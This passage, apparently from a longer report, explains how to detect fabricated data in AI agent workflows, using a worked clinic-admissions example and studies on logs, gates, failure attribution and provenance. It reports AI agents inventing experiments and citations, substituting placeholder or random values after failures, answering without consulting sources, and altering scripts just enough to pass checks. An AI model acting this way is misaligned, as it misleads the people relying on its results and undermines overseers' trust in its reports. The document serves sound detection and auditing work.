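The published version of the study, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), adds the fault closest to a placeholder step, "dataset fabrication", which means replacing, altering, subsampling or synthesizing data without clear disclosure. Detection accuracy across the five faults was 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with logs and code. The corresponding F1 scores, which combine the true-positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, were 0.42 and 0.81. If both measures describe the same balanced set of examples, they imply likelihood ratios of roughly 1.3 and 5. A flag would then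 raise a 10% prior chance of a fault to about 12% from the paper alone, or 36% with logs and code.

This update comes from the same team and uses the same two AI scientists, so it is not an independent replication. The team also warns that its auditor follows rules written for these particular faults and may miss unfamiliar or deliberately hidden ones.

*FARS* (2026), a report on an automated research system, describes an audit in which human reviewers compared the claims in the system's papers with the code, logs and raw outputs. Of 282 reviews, 124 mentioned at least one integrity failure. Twenty-one described fabricated results, and the reviewers classed 16 of those as formal violations. The audit can't show how many of these problems reviewers would have missed without the records, because no second group read only the papers. The most common complaint was poor experimental design, which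 a good reader can often see in a paper.

The difficulty also arises in research by humans. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One praised an AI reviewer for examining the code and finding a computational bias that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone."

### When reviewers reward invention

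Reviewers usually judge a paper's quality, and fabrication can make a paper look better. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place. They used five ways to make the papers persuasive, such as claiming very large improvements or adding elaborate statistics. Three other OpenAI models reviewed the papers using only the text. The researchers set one acceptance threshold to match the acceptance rate of about 32% at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

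At that threshold, the reviewers accepted 67% of the invented papers that claimed large improvements, and 82% at a slightly lower threshold. Acceptance was therefore no evidence that an experiment had taken place. The reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and accepted the paper anyway. o3 was the most likely of the three to raise concerns about integrity, but when it did, it still gave an acceptable score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the method of persuasion.

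Jiang and colleagues next asked the models directly whether papers contained fabricated or unsupported material, using 50 real conference submissions and 50 invented papers. When detection was its only task, o3 flagged 98% of the invented papers but also 84% of the real ones, a ratio of only 1.17. When it also had to write a review, it flagged 81.6% of the invented papers and 44.9% of the real ones. That ratio is 1.82, so a flag would raise a 10% prior chance of fabrication to about 17%. The o4-mini model did worse than chance on both versions. The samples were small, and the invented papers came from a different kind of writer than the real ones, so a model might have detected differences in style rather than fabrication. Even with that possible help, the models mostly did poorly.

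The researchers in that experiment asked for made-up content, but *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes it arising during ordinary revision. Their system starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement and writes a new paper. An AI reviewer comments on the draft, and a writing agent revises it. When the reviewer criticized the draft for having too few ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes), the writing agent often made some up, and the review score then rose.

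The team told the writing agent not to invent data or results, even if the feedback asked for a new experiment, but this was not enough. Giving the agent a structured summary of the experiments the system had actually run, with detailed settings and results, helped more. Even so, when the team compared the finished papers with the code and result files, it found descriptions of experiments that nobody had run. The main results contained none of these. They tended to appear in supporting analyses, where a reader is less likely to look.

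Choosing the draft with the highest review score could mean choosing a less sound one. For one of the three starting papers, two versions had higher review scores than the one the team selected, but the team passed them over because they contained more invented numbers and claims.

### Traces that invention leaves in the output

An output built on a placeholder is indistinguishable from a real one only if the placeholder is plausible, and many are not. The 100% scores in Luo and colleagues' experiment exceeded a known limit. A reader could spot a percentage above 100, a negative count or a journey faster than light in the same way, but would need to do some arithmetic to find other clues.

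GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, tests whether whole-number data could have produced a reported mean. The total of six admission counts must be a whole number, so their mean, rounded to one decimal place, can only end in .0, .2, .3, .5, .7 or .8. A mean of 93.4 is impossible, since a total of 560 gives 93.3 and 561 gives 93.5. Six of the ten final digits pass, so an agent that made up the mean at random would escape detection 60% of the time. With two decimal places, only 6 of 100 endings pass, so the test is much stronger. Once the sample reaches 100, the test cannot detect a false mean reported to two decimal places, because every ending is possible.

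The program statcheck applies a similar idea to p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It follows from the test statistic and the sample size, so statcheck can recompute it from the numbers in the text. If a paper reports a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.01, the numbers are inconsistent, because the two-sided p-value should be about 0.036.

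Repeated digits can also be a sign that a table was invented. Suppose a report gives the accuracy of four programs as 91.37%, 88.37%, 84.37% and 79.37%. If the two digits after the decimal point are independent and evenly distributed in real results, the chance that all four match is one in a million. A likely explanation is that an agent wrote one number and subtracted whole percentage points to get the rest. But the match can also be innocent, for example when a small test set allows only a few decimal endings, so the reviewer should find out how many items the test had.

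Even the 100 at clinic 6 is a slight clue that the count was invented. About one in ten real counts ends in 0, but people and models that make up a number may prefer round ones. If, for illustration, half of all invented counts ended in 0, the likelihood ratio would be 5, and a 10% prior chance that the count was invented would rise to about 36%, enough to justify a call to the clinic. If the script had stored 97 instead, this clue would not exist.

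A failed GRIM test or a value above its ceiling can be strong evidence of an error, because sound work rarely produces either. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that the work is sound. GRIM and statcheck check for numbers that are inconsistent with one another, which happens when an agent makes up a summary. In the clinic workflow, the invented number was an input, so the resulting mean of 93.3 passes GRIM, as would the true mean of 83.3.

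Software can look for less obvious patterns. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a method for detecting AI-fabricated tables from a paper alone, by looking for a mismatch between a table's textual structure and its numbers. The method can screen papers with few false alarms, which shows that invented and real tables differ on average. The paper recommends using it to choose which papers to examine by hand and warns against treating its results as proof. The method works less well on tables from previously unseen models. It also scores a whole paper by the median of its tables, so it can miss one suspicious table among normal ones. A placeholder step in a workflow often produces only one fabricated table, or a single fabricated cell.

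Reviewers also differ in whether they notice the clues in an output. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research tasks that people find easy, including judging whether data are valid given existing knowledge in a field. The best combination of model and harness solved 64.7% of the tasks in that category. An automated reviewer may therefore miss a clue that a person familiar with the subject would see immediately.

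### Checking the answer instead of the steps

For some tasks, a reviewer can ignore both the steps and the appearance of the output because they can check the answer independently. If an agent claims to have factorised a large number, the reviewer can multiply the factors to see whether they give that number. This is consistent with the argument about likelihood ratios, because the check provides new evidence from outside the output, which can be decisive.

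Known answers work the same way, as with the physics results that experts had reproduced for *PRBench*. Most users don't already have the answer they ask an agent for, but they can mix a few questions with known answers into a larger job. This tests the workflow in general but can miss a failure in a single step, such as one timeout at one clinic.

Recomputation is more widely available, but it is a useful check only if it is independent of the original method. If the clinic user reruns the fetching agent's script while clinic 6 is still out of reach, the script stores 100 again and the two reports agree. The user would get either 40 or a visible failure by telephoning clinic 6 or querying it with a script that has no fallback.

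A rerun can also repeat an error in the method. Jr. AI Scientist had to improve a program that distinguishes familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The test code processed the two groups in separate batches, and the agent adjusted the scores using statistics from each batch. Because each batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, the statistics differed between the groups regardless of the method's quality, and performance seemed to improve. Rerunning the code would produce the same false gain.

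An agent asked to recompute a result may instead copy the expected number from the paper or a file. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes Artisan, an earlier system that checks whether an agent calculated a result or only copied a value already stored with the code. The paper also notes that a failed rerun may be due to the checker's computer setup rather than a fault in the original work.

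*ReproBridge* (2026), a study of how to make machine-learning code easier to reproduce, found that a matching number may not be enough to show that a reproduction is valid. Models attempted to reproduce published measurements, and an auditor then examined the evidence of execution behind the attempts whose numbers matched and ruled some of them invalid. One attempt involved a substitution that only the evidence of execution could expose, because the measured durations still fell within the accepted range.

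The need for step review therefore varies with the task:

| Task | Check that doesn't need the steps | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factorising a number | Multiply the factors | Nothing about the answer |
| Averaging figures that the user supplied | Calculate the average again | Whether the supplied figures are right |
| Booking a flight | Look up the reservation with the airline | Whether the agent followed the user's rules |
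| Collecting figures from outside sources | Collect them again by a separate route | Figures that the source has since changed or deleted |
| Running a long simulation | Have someone else program and run it | Often too expensive to do |
| Measuring something that happens once | None | Whether anyone took the measurement |

Checking the answer is the better choice when it is quick and the user cares only about the answer. A user with six clinics can telephone all of them in less time than it takes to read the transcripts. With 600 clinics, the user could telephone a random sample of 30. If one of the 600 figures is invented, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If 60 are invented, the chance of including at least one is about 96%. Spot checks are likely to expose a workflow that invents data often, but they usually miss a single invented figure.

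Some users also need to know how an agent reached a correct result. In Mohammadi's simulation, the agent that skipped the eligibility check sometimes replied correctly and paid the right amount to an eligible customer. A manager who wanted to know whether the agent had checked eligibility before paying would have to look at the steps.

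## What a step-level log records and how it is checked

What a reviewer can establish from a log depends on which fields it has and on whether the harness or the agent wrote them. A list of events marked "ok", for example, would not show whether clinic 6 ever replied, because the script that stored the invented 100 also ended normally.

### The fields of a step

| Field | What a reviewer can do with it |
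|---|---|
| Run, step and parent identifiers | Trace a tool call to the agent that made it, and to whichever agent started that one |
| Agent and model version | Find other runs by the same version if it turns out to be faulty |
| Exact input | See what an agent had to work with, including what the orchestrator left out |
| Tool name and arguments | See what the agent requested, such as which clinic and which date |
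| Raw return | Compare the tool's reply with what the agent reported |
| Error status | Find failed calls without reading every reply |
| Start and end time | Order the steps, date a stored reply and notice a call that took unusually long |
| Fingerprints of files read and written | Confirm that one step read the same file that another step wrote |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one cell of the clinic table changes its fingerprint. If the writing step and the reading step recorded the same fingerprint, the analysing agent read exactly what the script wrote.

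The log has to record the exact arguments of each tool call. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin et al., 2026) describes a climate-data tool that stored a file covering June to August and later returned it for a request covering all twelve months. The tool's message reported that it had found a stored copy but didn't mention the months, and nothing else the agent read showed that nine were missing.

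A log can also cover some parts of a run in detail and omit others. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording whole runs, individual calls and messages between agents. A record of calls would contain the timeout at clinic 6, but a reviewer would also need the messages to learn that the orchestrator received only "Saved admissions for all six clinics".

Parent identifiers matter most when several agents keep separate logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so tracing a request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. If a shared identifier were passed along with the request, its entries could be matched directly across those logs.

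### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which records one timed operation with a name, a status and a reference to its parent span. The spans of one run form a trace. The project's conventions for generative AI set common field names for operations such as calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool, so that different programs can read the same trace.

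The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had not issued an official release by 21 August. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a November paper on the costs of agent systems, still lists their status as "Development", which means field names can change.

Companies have started using the format anyway. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform in October, as a public beta. OpenAI's agent toolkit records model calls, tool calls and hand-offs by default, in its own format, according to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026). With other frameworks, engineers have to find where to attach the recording code, match each operation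 to the conventions, and repeat the job as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents does much of this work and engineers review the result.

The default settings matter more to a reviewer than the names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version before the move, recommends recording a tool's name but makes its arguments and result optional. Recording software should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. According to Wang, the new repository also makes capturing prompts and replies opt-in.

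Under those defaults, the trace of the clinic run would show that the fetching agent ran a script and that the call ended without an error. The trace would conform to the conventions but omit both the fallback line and the 100. The developer would also have to add the fingerprints, since the convention for tool calls has no field for them.

The default is sensible, especially for medical data. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive or bulky content store it separately, under its own access controls, and put a reference to it in the span. A reviewer with permission can then open the content, and everyone else sees only the structure of the run.

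### The harness's record and the agent's account

A log usually mixes entries written by ordinary code with text written by the model. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a logging tool that puts a wrapper, a thin layer of code, around each function an agent can use. The wrapper records the function's name, a summary of its arguments and the time, and then runs the function. Afterwards it records the duration and a summary of the result, or the error if the function fails. The model writes none of these entries, but if its reply contains a separate passage of reasoning, the tool stores that too, under a different label.

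Keeping stated reasoning apart from recorded events is useful because stated reasoning is weaker evidence that work took place. Unless records are falsified, a harness normally records a reply from clinic 6 only if it received one, whereas a model can write "I queried all six clinics" whether or not it did. The model's sentence could therefore be common even in runs where the clinic never answered, while a recorded reply would be rare in those runs. The summaries in *AgentTrace* are a drawback because a result summarised as "six rows" would omit the numbers a reviewer needs.

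Fluent explanations can also make a wrong result look right. One of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems sent latitude and longitude to a biodiversity database in the wrong order for more than two years, so its species lists were for the wrong locations. One answer about an inland garden included a deep-sea fish, with the explanation that it "signals proximity to marine systems". Such answers repeatedly passed casual review, and the team found the error only by inspecting the code, although the arguments of a single call would have shown the swapped coordinates.

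An agent's account is more useful when it contains an admission. In another of the group's systems, an agent comparing climate models with reference data used a land mask, which separates land from sea, from one of the models being compared, and acknowledged the shortcut in a code comment. A reviewer can search for such comments, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent took no shortcuts.

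*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that even a complete harness record shows what happened in a session but establishes nothing about the outcome. If clinic 6 itself had sent a wrong count, the record would not reveal the error.

### The log of the clinic run

A log of the clinic run might look like this, without the full inputs, versions and clock times:

| Step | Parent | Action | Return | Status | Seconds |
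|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run | Orchestrator starts the fetching agent | "Saved admissions for all six clinics" | ok | 47 |
| 2 | 1 | Fetching agent writes the script (fingerprint a41c) | File saved | ok | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | Fetching agent runs the script (a41c), which writes the table (7be2) | "6 rows saved" | ok | 33 |
| 4–8 | 3 | Script queries clinics 1 to 5 | 82, 95, 104, 88, 91 | ok | 0.5 each |
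| **9** | **3** | **Script queries clinic 6** | **None** | **timeout** | **30** |
| 10 | Run | Orchestrator starts the analysing agent | "The mean is 93.3" | ok | 9 |
| 11 | 10 | Analysing agent reads the table (7be2) | Six rows, the last of them 100 | ok | 0.1 |
| 12 | 10 | Analysing agent calculates the mean | 93.3 | ok | 0.1 |
| 13 | Run | Orchestrator starts the writing agent | The report | ok | 12 |

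Step 9 reveals the substitution, because the table has a number in its sixth row even though Clinic 6 returned nothing. The fingerprint 7be2 shows that the analysing agent read the same table the script had written, so nobody added the 100 in between. The reviewer can then open the script saved at step 2 and find the fallback line.

Step 9 is in the log only because the harness recorded the script's requests. If it had recorded only the agent's own tool calls, the log would have ended at step 3 and every line in it would have read "ok". The reviewer would then have had to read the script, and the only other clue would have been its running time of 33 seconds, compared with about three seconds in total for six normal replies.

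A program can make the same comparison by checking that every row in the table has a successful reply from the matching clinic. Clinic 6 has a row and no reply, so the check fails. The check doesn't depend on whether the number looks plausible, so it would also catch a stored 97, which a reader couldn't identify as an error from the final report alone.

### A model that never opened the datasheet

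Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a failure that only a record of tool calls exposed. At the chip maker Infineon, engineers use an agent to extract values, such as a sensor's operating temperature, from the datasheets of electronic components. The agent has tools for loading a datasheet, reading a section, searching the text and extracting a table. While testing models for this service, Ye and Lin found that a version of Qwen had given the correct value for every test item without calling any tools, and had invented the passages it cited.

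The cause was an output-format setting that the harness used to make the model answer in a fixed structure. With Anthropic's models, the setting affects only the last message, so the agent can use its tools first. The server running Qwen enforced the structure from the first token (fragment of text) the model produced. A tool call has to begin with a token that does not fit the structure, so the server blocked tool calls and the model could only fill in the answer.

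The correct values may have come from the model's training or from the prompt, which a code review found was leaking the answers in two ways. In either case, the standard test, which compares the extracted value with the datasheet, counted the runs as successes. Ye and Lin closed both leaks before the experiments that follow. A workflow can therefore pass a test with known answers without doing the extraction, if the model already has those answers. It could still fail on a new component that the model has no information about.

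Ye and Lin fixed the fault by having the model submit its answer through a tool call. They then wrote two rules that look only at which tools an agent called:

- *Tool-bypass* flags a run that made no navigation call, meaning that the agent never used a tool to read the datasheet.
- *Verification-skipped* flags a run that navigated but never used text search or table extraction, the tools for a second look.

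To measure false alarms, Ye and Lin ran each of three models three times on each of 25 items. Of these 225 runs, 207 gave the correct value, and the rules flagged none of the 207. Runs on the same item resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 207 independent trials. Ye and Lin calculate that the true false-positive rate could be as high as 4% if each item-model pair counts as one trial, or about 11% if each item does.

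They also planted 50 faults in runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, withholding the navigation tools in 25 runs and the cross-check tools in the other 25. They set the answer to a correct value each time. The rules caught all 50 faults, while comparing values caught none.

The perfect score was guaranteed, because an agent without navigation tools cannot make a navigation call and the rule flags every run that lacks one. The test shows that the detector works as programmed, but it doesn't measure what share of real faults the detector would find. The rules are also easy to satisfy. Every clean run used a cross-check tool, five times on average, so an agent could become much more careless before either rule flagged it.

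Both rules miss an agent that calls the right tools but reads the wrong document. Ye and Lin tested this in 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1 by having the tools return either empty text or another component's datasheet. The agents answered in only 8 runs, all incorrectly, and in 6 of those they reported information from the wrong datasheet. Claude, for example, answered a question about a light sensor by copying a row about a motor driver. Searching the correct datasheet for the quoted text flagged all 11 runs that contained a quotation, but in 5 of those the agent had rightly declined to answer.

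The clinic run would pass equivalents of both rules if the script had also queried each clinic's records a second time, because the log would contain the required calls. To catch the invented 100, a check has to look at whether each call succeeded and compare the results with the table.

Engineers have run 126 jobs on the live service, but the logging covers only 17 of them, and no rule has flagged any. A person found the original failure by reading a trace. After a later change to its server, Qwen stopped making proper tool calls. Every request still returned a success code, but the record of calls showed this fault too.

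### Gates in four Earth-science systems

Kuznetsov and colleagues use some of their checks as gates, which stop a run or reject a piece of work before it goes further. They developed these in response to failures in their own systems, and they list 28 incidents from four of those systems, which were built between 2023 and 2026 for climate and environmental data.

| What went wrong | Resulting gate |
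|---|---|
| After a failed download, agents filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers | A program inspects the agent's code and treats this pattern as a reason to stop |
| Synthetic stand-ins cited real datasets as their source | The team bans synthetic fallbacks, and a tool that can't reach its source must return a failure naming what is missing |
| Of 21 publication identifiers in a literature review, 7 had never appeared in the agent's search results | A program compares every identifier with the sources the agent retrieved |
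| An agent retrieved the same temperature data five times and calculated nothing | A run fails if an agent retrieves data three or more times without deriving any statistic |

The clinic script broke the rule against synthetic fallbacks. The rule required it to return a message that clinic 6 was missing, which the later agents would have received along with the five real figures.

The citation gate depends on the log because a program can check a reference against the search results only if the harness saved them. The gate rejects any reference missing from those results, including real publications that the model produced from its training data as well as invented ones. That is reasonable if the text presents the reference as something the agent found and consulted.

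The gate against retrieval without analysis is cruder. An agent can pass by retrieving data twice and ignoring them, or by computing a pointless average. Like the format checks that favour invented values, the gate tests for a sign of work but can't establish that the work was good.

The gate against random numbers has stopped code in practice, but Kuznetsov and colleagues didn't compare runs with and without their gates. They warn that the incidents are not a representative sample. Their account is good evidence that these failures occur, but it doesn't estimate how often the gates prevent them or block sound work.

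Other incidents were discovered only when someone read the logs. In one session, the climate data failed to arrive and the system still wrote a fluent answer without warning the user. In another, an agent lost access to a high-resolution climate model, substituted a different version and recorded the change accurately, but nobody noticed until a later audit. The system that had answered without climate data also had a broken literature search at one stage, and its harness recorded each crash as an empty search result. An error-status field is of little use when the harness records a failure as a success. The team discovered the problem from 28 identical errors in the logs.

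### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers have also tested whether a model can read the log of a failed run and identify the step responsible, a task they call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method identifies this step. Agent accuracy is how often it identifies the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps. In the clinic run, the responsible step would be step 2, where the fetching agent wrote the fallback line, because the timeout at step 9 would have done no harm if the script had reported it.

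Much of this work builds on datasets from 2025. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes Who&When as a set of 184 failed runs, each labeled with the decisive step. TRAIL tests whether models can locate errors in agent traces, and MAST sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into types. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues treat both as founding works on debugging from traces.

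The exact step responsible for a failure remains hard to find. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares methods on Who&When and finds that all of them are markedly less accurate at identifying the step than the agent. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small Qwen model, many guesses on the harder part of Who&When were off by more than 30 steps.

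Stronger models and methods do considerably better. *DeFA* (2026) presents a method that links each step to the sources it used and the later steps it affected. In the paper's main comparison, the method named the exact step in up to 52.7% of runs and beat the strongest alternative by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper also uses Who&When Pro, a benchmark with runs from eight agent frameworks. On the benchmark's text portion, a model that examined the log step by step found the exact step in 66.0% to 71.7% of runs and came within three steps in about 87%. DeFA scored higher with every model, but it classified the kind of error with only 34% to 41% accuracy.

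These scores measure how well a method diagnoses a known failure. Every run in Who&When failed, so the scores don't measure whether a method can detect a failure, or how often it would wrongly identify an error in a sound run. The clinic user doesn't know that anything failed, but someone who has already telephoned clinic 6 and learned that the count was 40 could use such a method to look for the cause.

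### Logs that are too long to read

Logs can be so long that few users would read them. *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), published by CNCF, which hosts OpenTelemetry, describes a coding agent's records as "a wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to make sense of. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, argues that redundant and noisy logs also make it harder for language models to find the step at fault. Zhu's alternative scores the steps without generating text. On the Who&When benchmark, it found the right step more often than the language-model methods and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

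Reading a small random sample of steps usually misses a single fault. If one of 40 steps is bad and a reviewer reads 4 at random, the chance of finding it is 10%. A rule can check all 40 steps, and it will find the bad one if it covers that kind of fault.

Rules have a different cost, because each step is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose a rule wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one step in a sound run of 40 is then

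1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

At an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance is about 4%. A rule for long logs therefore has to be very precise, and it helps if the reviewer can dismiss a false alarm quickly. In the clinic log, a flag on step 9 would lead the reviewer to the script and the table, which take a few minutes to read however long the rest of the log is.

Discarding routine entries also shortens a log, but it risks removing entries that matter. A filter that removed individual network requests as noise would delete step 9. A filter that kept only failed steps would retain the timeout but delete the script that explains the 100.

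A clearer display may help people who do read logs. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, interviewed 12 practitioners at their company about working with multi-agent systems. One said that when something is wrong, "the agents are very good at just going through". The researchers then built a tool that turns a log into a flowchart and uses a language model to score each task's output.

Eight colleagues tried to improve two faulty workflows, one for designing a webpage and one for writing a review of related research. Each used both XAGEN and a combination of raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best. Several said the scores helped them find the agent responsible for an error.

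The study is small and records only opinions. The researchers did not measure how quickly or accurately participants found errors, and sessions lasted 20 minutes. The planted faults were also visible in the final product, such as a webpage without its styling. A placeholder step is harder to find. A flowchart of the clinic run would show the fetching agent delivering a complete table, and a model that compared this table with the task might well give it a good score.

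### Checking during a run or afterwards

The rule that each row needs a successful reply could run right after step 3 or a week later. Right after step 3, it would act as a gate, stopping the table before the analysing agent read it. The fetching agent could then try clinic 6 again or leave the cell blank. If the cell were blank, the report would give a mean of 92.0 for five clinics and state that the sixth was missing. An audit a week later could find the same fault, but the user might already have acted on the 93.3 figure.

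A gate has to work quickly, and it can catch only failures that someone anticipated. An audit can use the whole log, a slower and more careful reviewer, and rules written after the run. Ye and Lin wrote their two rules only after a person had noticed the missing tool calls. A company that had kept its old traces could apply such rules to all of them.

A false alarm in an audit wastes some of the auditor's time, but at a gate it can halt a sound run. Ye and Lin therefore recommend sending a run that shows their warning signs to a person instead of blocking it automatically. Kuznetsov and colleagues reserve hard stops for patterns that have almost no innocent explanation, such as random numbers in place of climate data. The missing reply from clinic 6 is less clear-cut, because the figure might have come from a legitimate stored copy. A gate could accept such a copy if the log included its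 date and source.

Agents can also work around gates. When Kuznetsov and colleagues' code checker rejects a script, it returns an explanation so that the agent can repair the fault, but the agent may instead change the script just enough to pass. If the gate at step 3 requires a successful reply from clinic 6, an agent could pass by requesting the clinic's home page, which would return a success code but no admissions figure. An auditor can recognise this if the log contains the rejected script, the gate's explanation and the new request.

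## Tracing a value back to the step that produced it

A log lists events, while provenance links each piece of data to the data and steps it came from. A provenance record would connect the 100 in the table to the line of code that stored it, but no entry in the clinic log does.

Buneman, Khanna and Tan observed in *Data Provenance* (2001) that the record of where a value came from typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform a database. The copied number is still readable, but nothing in the new table shows its source.

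### Where, why and how

Database researchers have separately defined several kinds of link between two pieces of data. *Why and Where* describes provenance as both the origin of a piece of data and the process by which it reached the database. It distinguishes where-provenance, the location in the source from which a query took a value, from why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether the result exists.

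Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain both with an online travel portal. Three of its rows are enough to show the difference:

| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agencies | BayTours, San Francisco, phone 415-1200 |
| B | Tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
| C | Tours | BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400 |

Suppose a query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours, and one line of the result is "BayTours, 415-1200". The where-provenance of the phone number is the phone cell of row A, the agency's entry. The why-provenance of the whole line is two sets of rows, {A, B} and {A, C}, because the agency's entry and either of its boat tours (rows B and C) are enough to produce the line. Cheney and colleagues call each of these sets a witness.

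Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added how-provenance, which also records how the source rows combine. They treat each row as a variable, multiply the rows that a query joins, and add up the alternative ways of reaching the same result. The BayTours line becomes

A × B + A × C

Such a formula is useful when someone stops trusting part of the source. In Green and colleagues' example, two results both draw on source rows r and s. One has the formula 2r² + rs and the other 2s² + rs, where 2r² means that two derivations each use r twice. A plain list of contributing rows is the same for both. If r turns out to be wrong, a reviewer can set it to 0, which reduces the first formula to 0 and the second to 2s². The first result then has no derivations left, but the second can still be derived from s alone. Witnesses would also show this difference, but not the number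 of derivations or that some use a row twice.

These definitions cover queries that select and combine rows, so they must be extended to cover an average, but the same questions apply to the clinic report. The analysing agent computed the mean of 93.3 instead of copying it, so it has no where-provenance. Its why-provenance is all six rows of the table. The where-provenance of the 100 listed for clinic 6 is the sixth row of the saved table and, before that, the fallback line in the script.

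A value's provenance also depends on how a particular run produced it. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same answer can still differ in provenance. For instance, one query may take the name "BayTours" from the list of agencies while the other takes it from the list of tours. A reviewer who recomputes a figure by a different method may therefore confirm the figure without learning where the original run got it.

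### A common vocabulary

A multi-agent workflow mixes queries with scripts, model calls and files, so its records need more general terms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has published a vocabulary for such records called PROV. According to *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), PROV has three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is the person or software responsible for an activity. Both the clinic user and the language models are agents under this definition.

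| PROV relation | What it links | Example from the clinic run |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to data it consumed | The calculation used the saved table |
| wasGeneratedBy | Data to the activity that produced them | The table came out of the script's run |
| wasDerivedFrom | Data to earlier data | The mean came from the six admission figures |
| wasInformedBy | An activity to another that fed into it | The calculation relied on the script's run |
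| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to the agent responsible | The analysing agent did the calculation |
| wasAttributedTo | Data to the agent responsible | The writing agent wrote the report |

People who use PROV still have to decide what counts as a derivation. *Dependency Provenance in Agent Based Modeling* (Chen, Plale and Evans, 2013) applies PROV to a simulation whose "agents" are simulated wolves and sheep, and it counts conditions as sources. If a line of code changes a sheep's energy only when a certain setting is on, the paper treats the new energy as derived from that setting, even though the setting supplies no number. Under this rule, the 100 in the clinic table derives from the timeout, because the script stores it only when a request fails. A recorder that follows only the movement of data would not record this link.

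Chen and colleagues also argue that a list of the relevant input data doesn't explain a result without the relevant part of the program. The 100 is an extreme case because no input supplied it, so the code is the entire explanation.

### Working back from 93.3

With links of this kind, tracing a reported value becomes a short procedure:

1. Start with the reported value.
2. If the value came from outside the run, for example in a clinic's reply, mark the branch "external source" and stop.
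3. Otherwise, look up what the value derives from. If the record has no such link, mark the branch "no source" and stop.
4. If there are links, follow each of them and repeat from step 2.

The procedure always ends, because a value can derive only from earlier ones. Skipping values the trace has already visited saves time in a large run.

For the clinic report, the trace goes from 93.3 to the total of 560, and from there to the six figures in the saved table. It then splits into six branches:

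| Figure in the table | What it derives from | End of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | Reply from clinic 1 | External source |
| 95 | Reply from clinic 2 | External source |
| 104 | Reply from clinic 3 | External source |
| 88 | Reply from clinic 4 | External source |
| 91 | Reply from clinic 5 | External source |
| **100** | **A constant in the script's fallback line** | **No source** |

Even a reviewer who knows nothing about the timeout would question the sixth figure, because its branch has no source.

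A branch without a source isn't always a fault. If the clinics had reported weekly totals, the script would have divided them by 7, which would also be a constant without a source. The reviewer has to decide whether the task required the number to come from outside, as it did for the patient count but not for the number of days in a week.

The trace also needs links between individual figures. The clinic log has fingerprints only for whole files. At that level, the mean comes from the table, the table comes from the script's run, and the run received five replies, all from genuine external sources. The timeout delivered no data, so it adds no branch to the trace. A reviewer using a file-level trace would therefore pass the report unless they counted the replies and noticed that there should be six.

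Recording finer links takes more storage. Chen and colleagues logged each time their simulation read or wrote a variable. After 400 rounds, the simulation had more than 112,000 sheep, and the log held about 28 million entries and took up 773 megabytes. A script that queries six clinics would produce a far smaller log, but a workflow that processes millions of rows could run into the same problem.

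A reviewer can also follow the links forwards. A forward trace from the 100 reaches the total, the mean, and the report's statement that the figures range from 82 at clinic 1 to 104 at clinic 3. The lower end of that range is wrong, but the upper end happens to be right. A forward trace identifies what the reviewer needs to recheck, and some of it usually turns out to be correct.

### Influence and support

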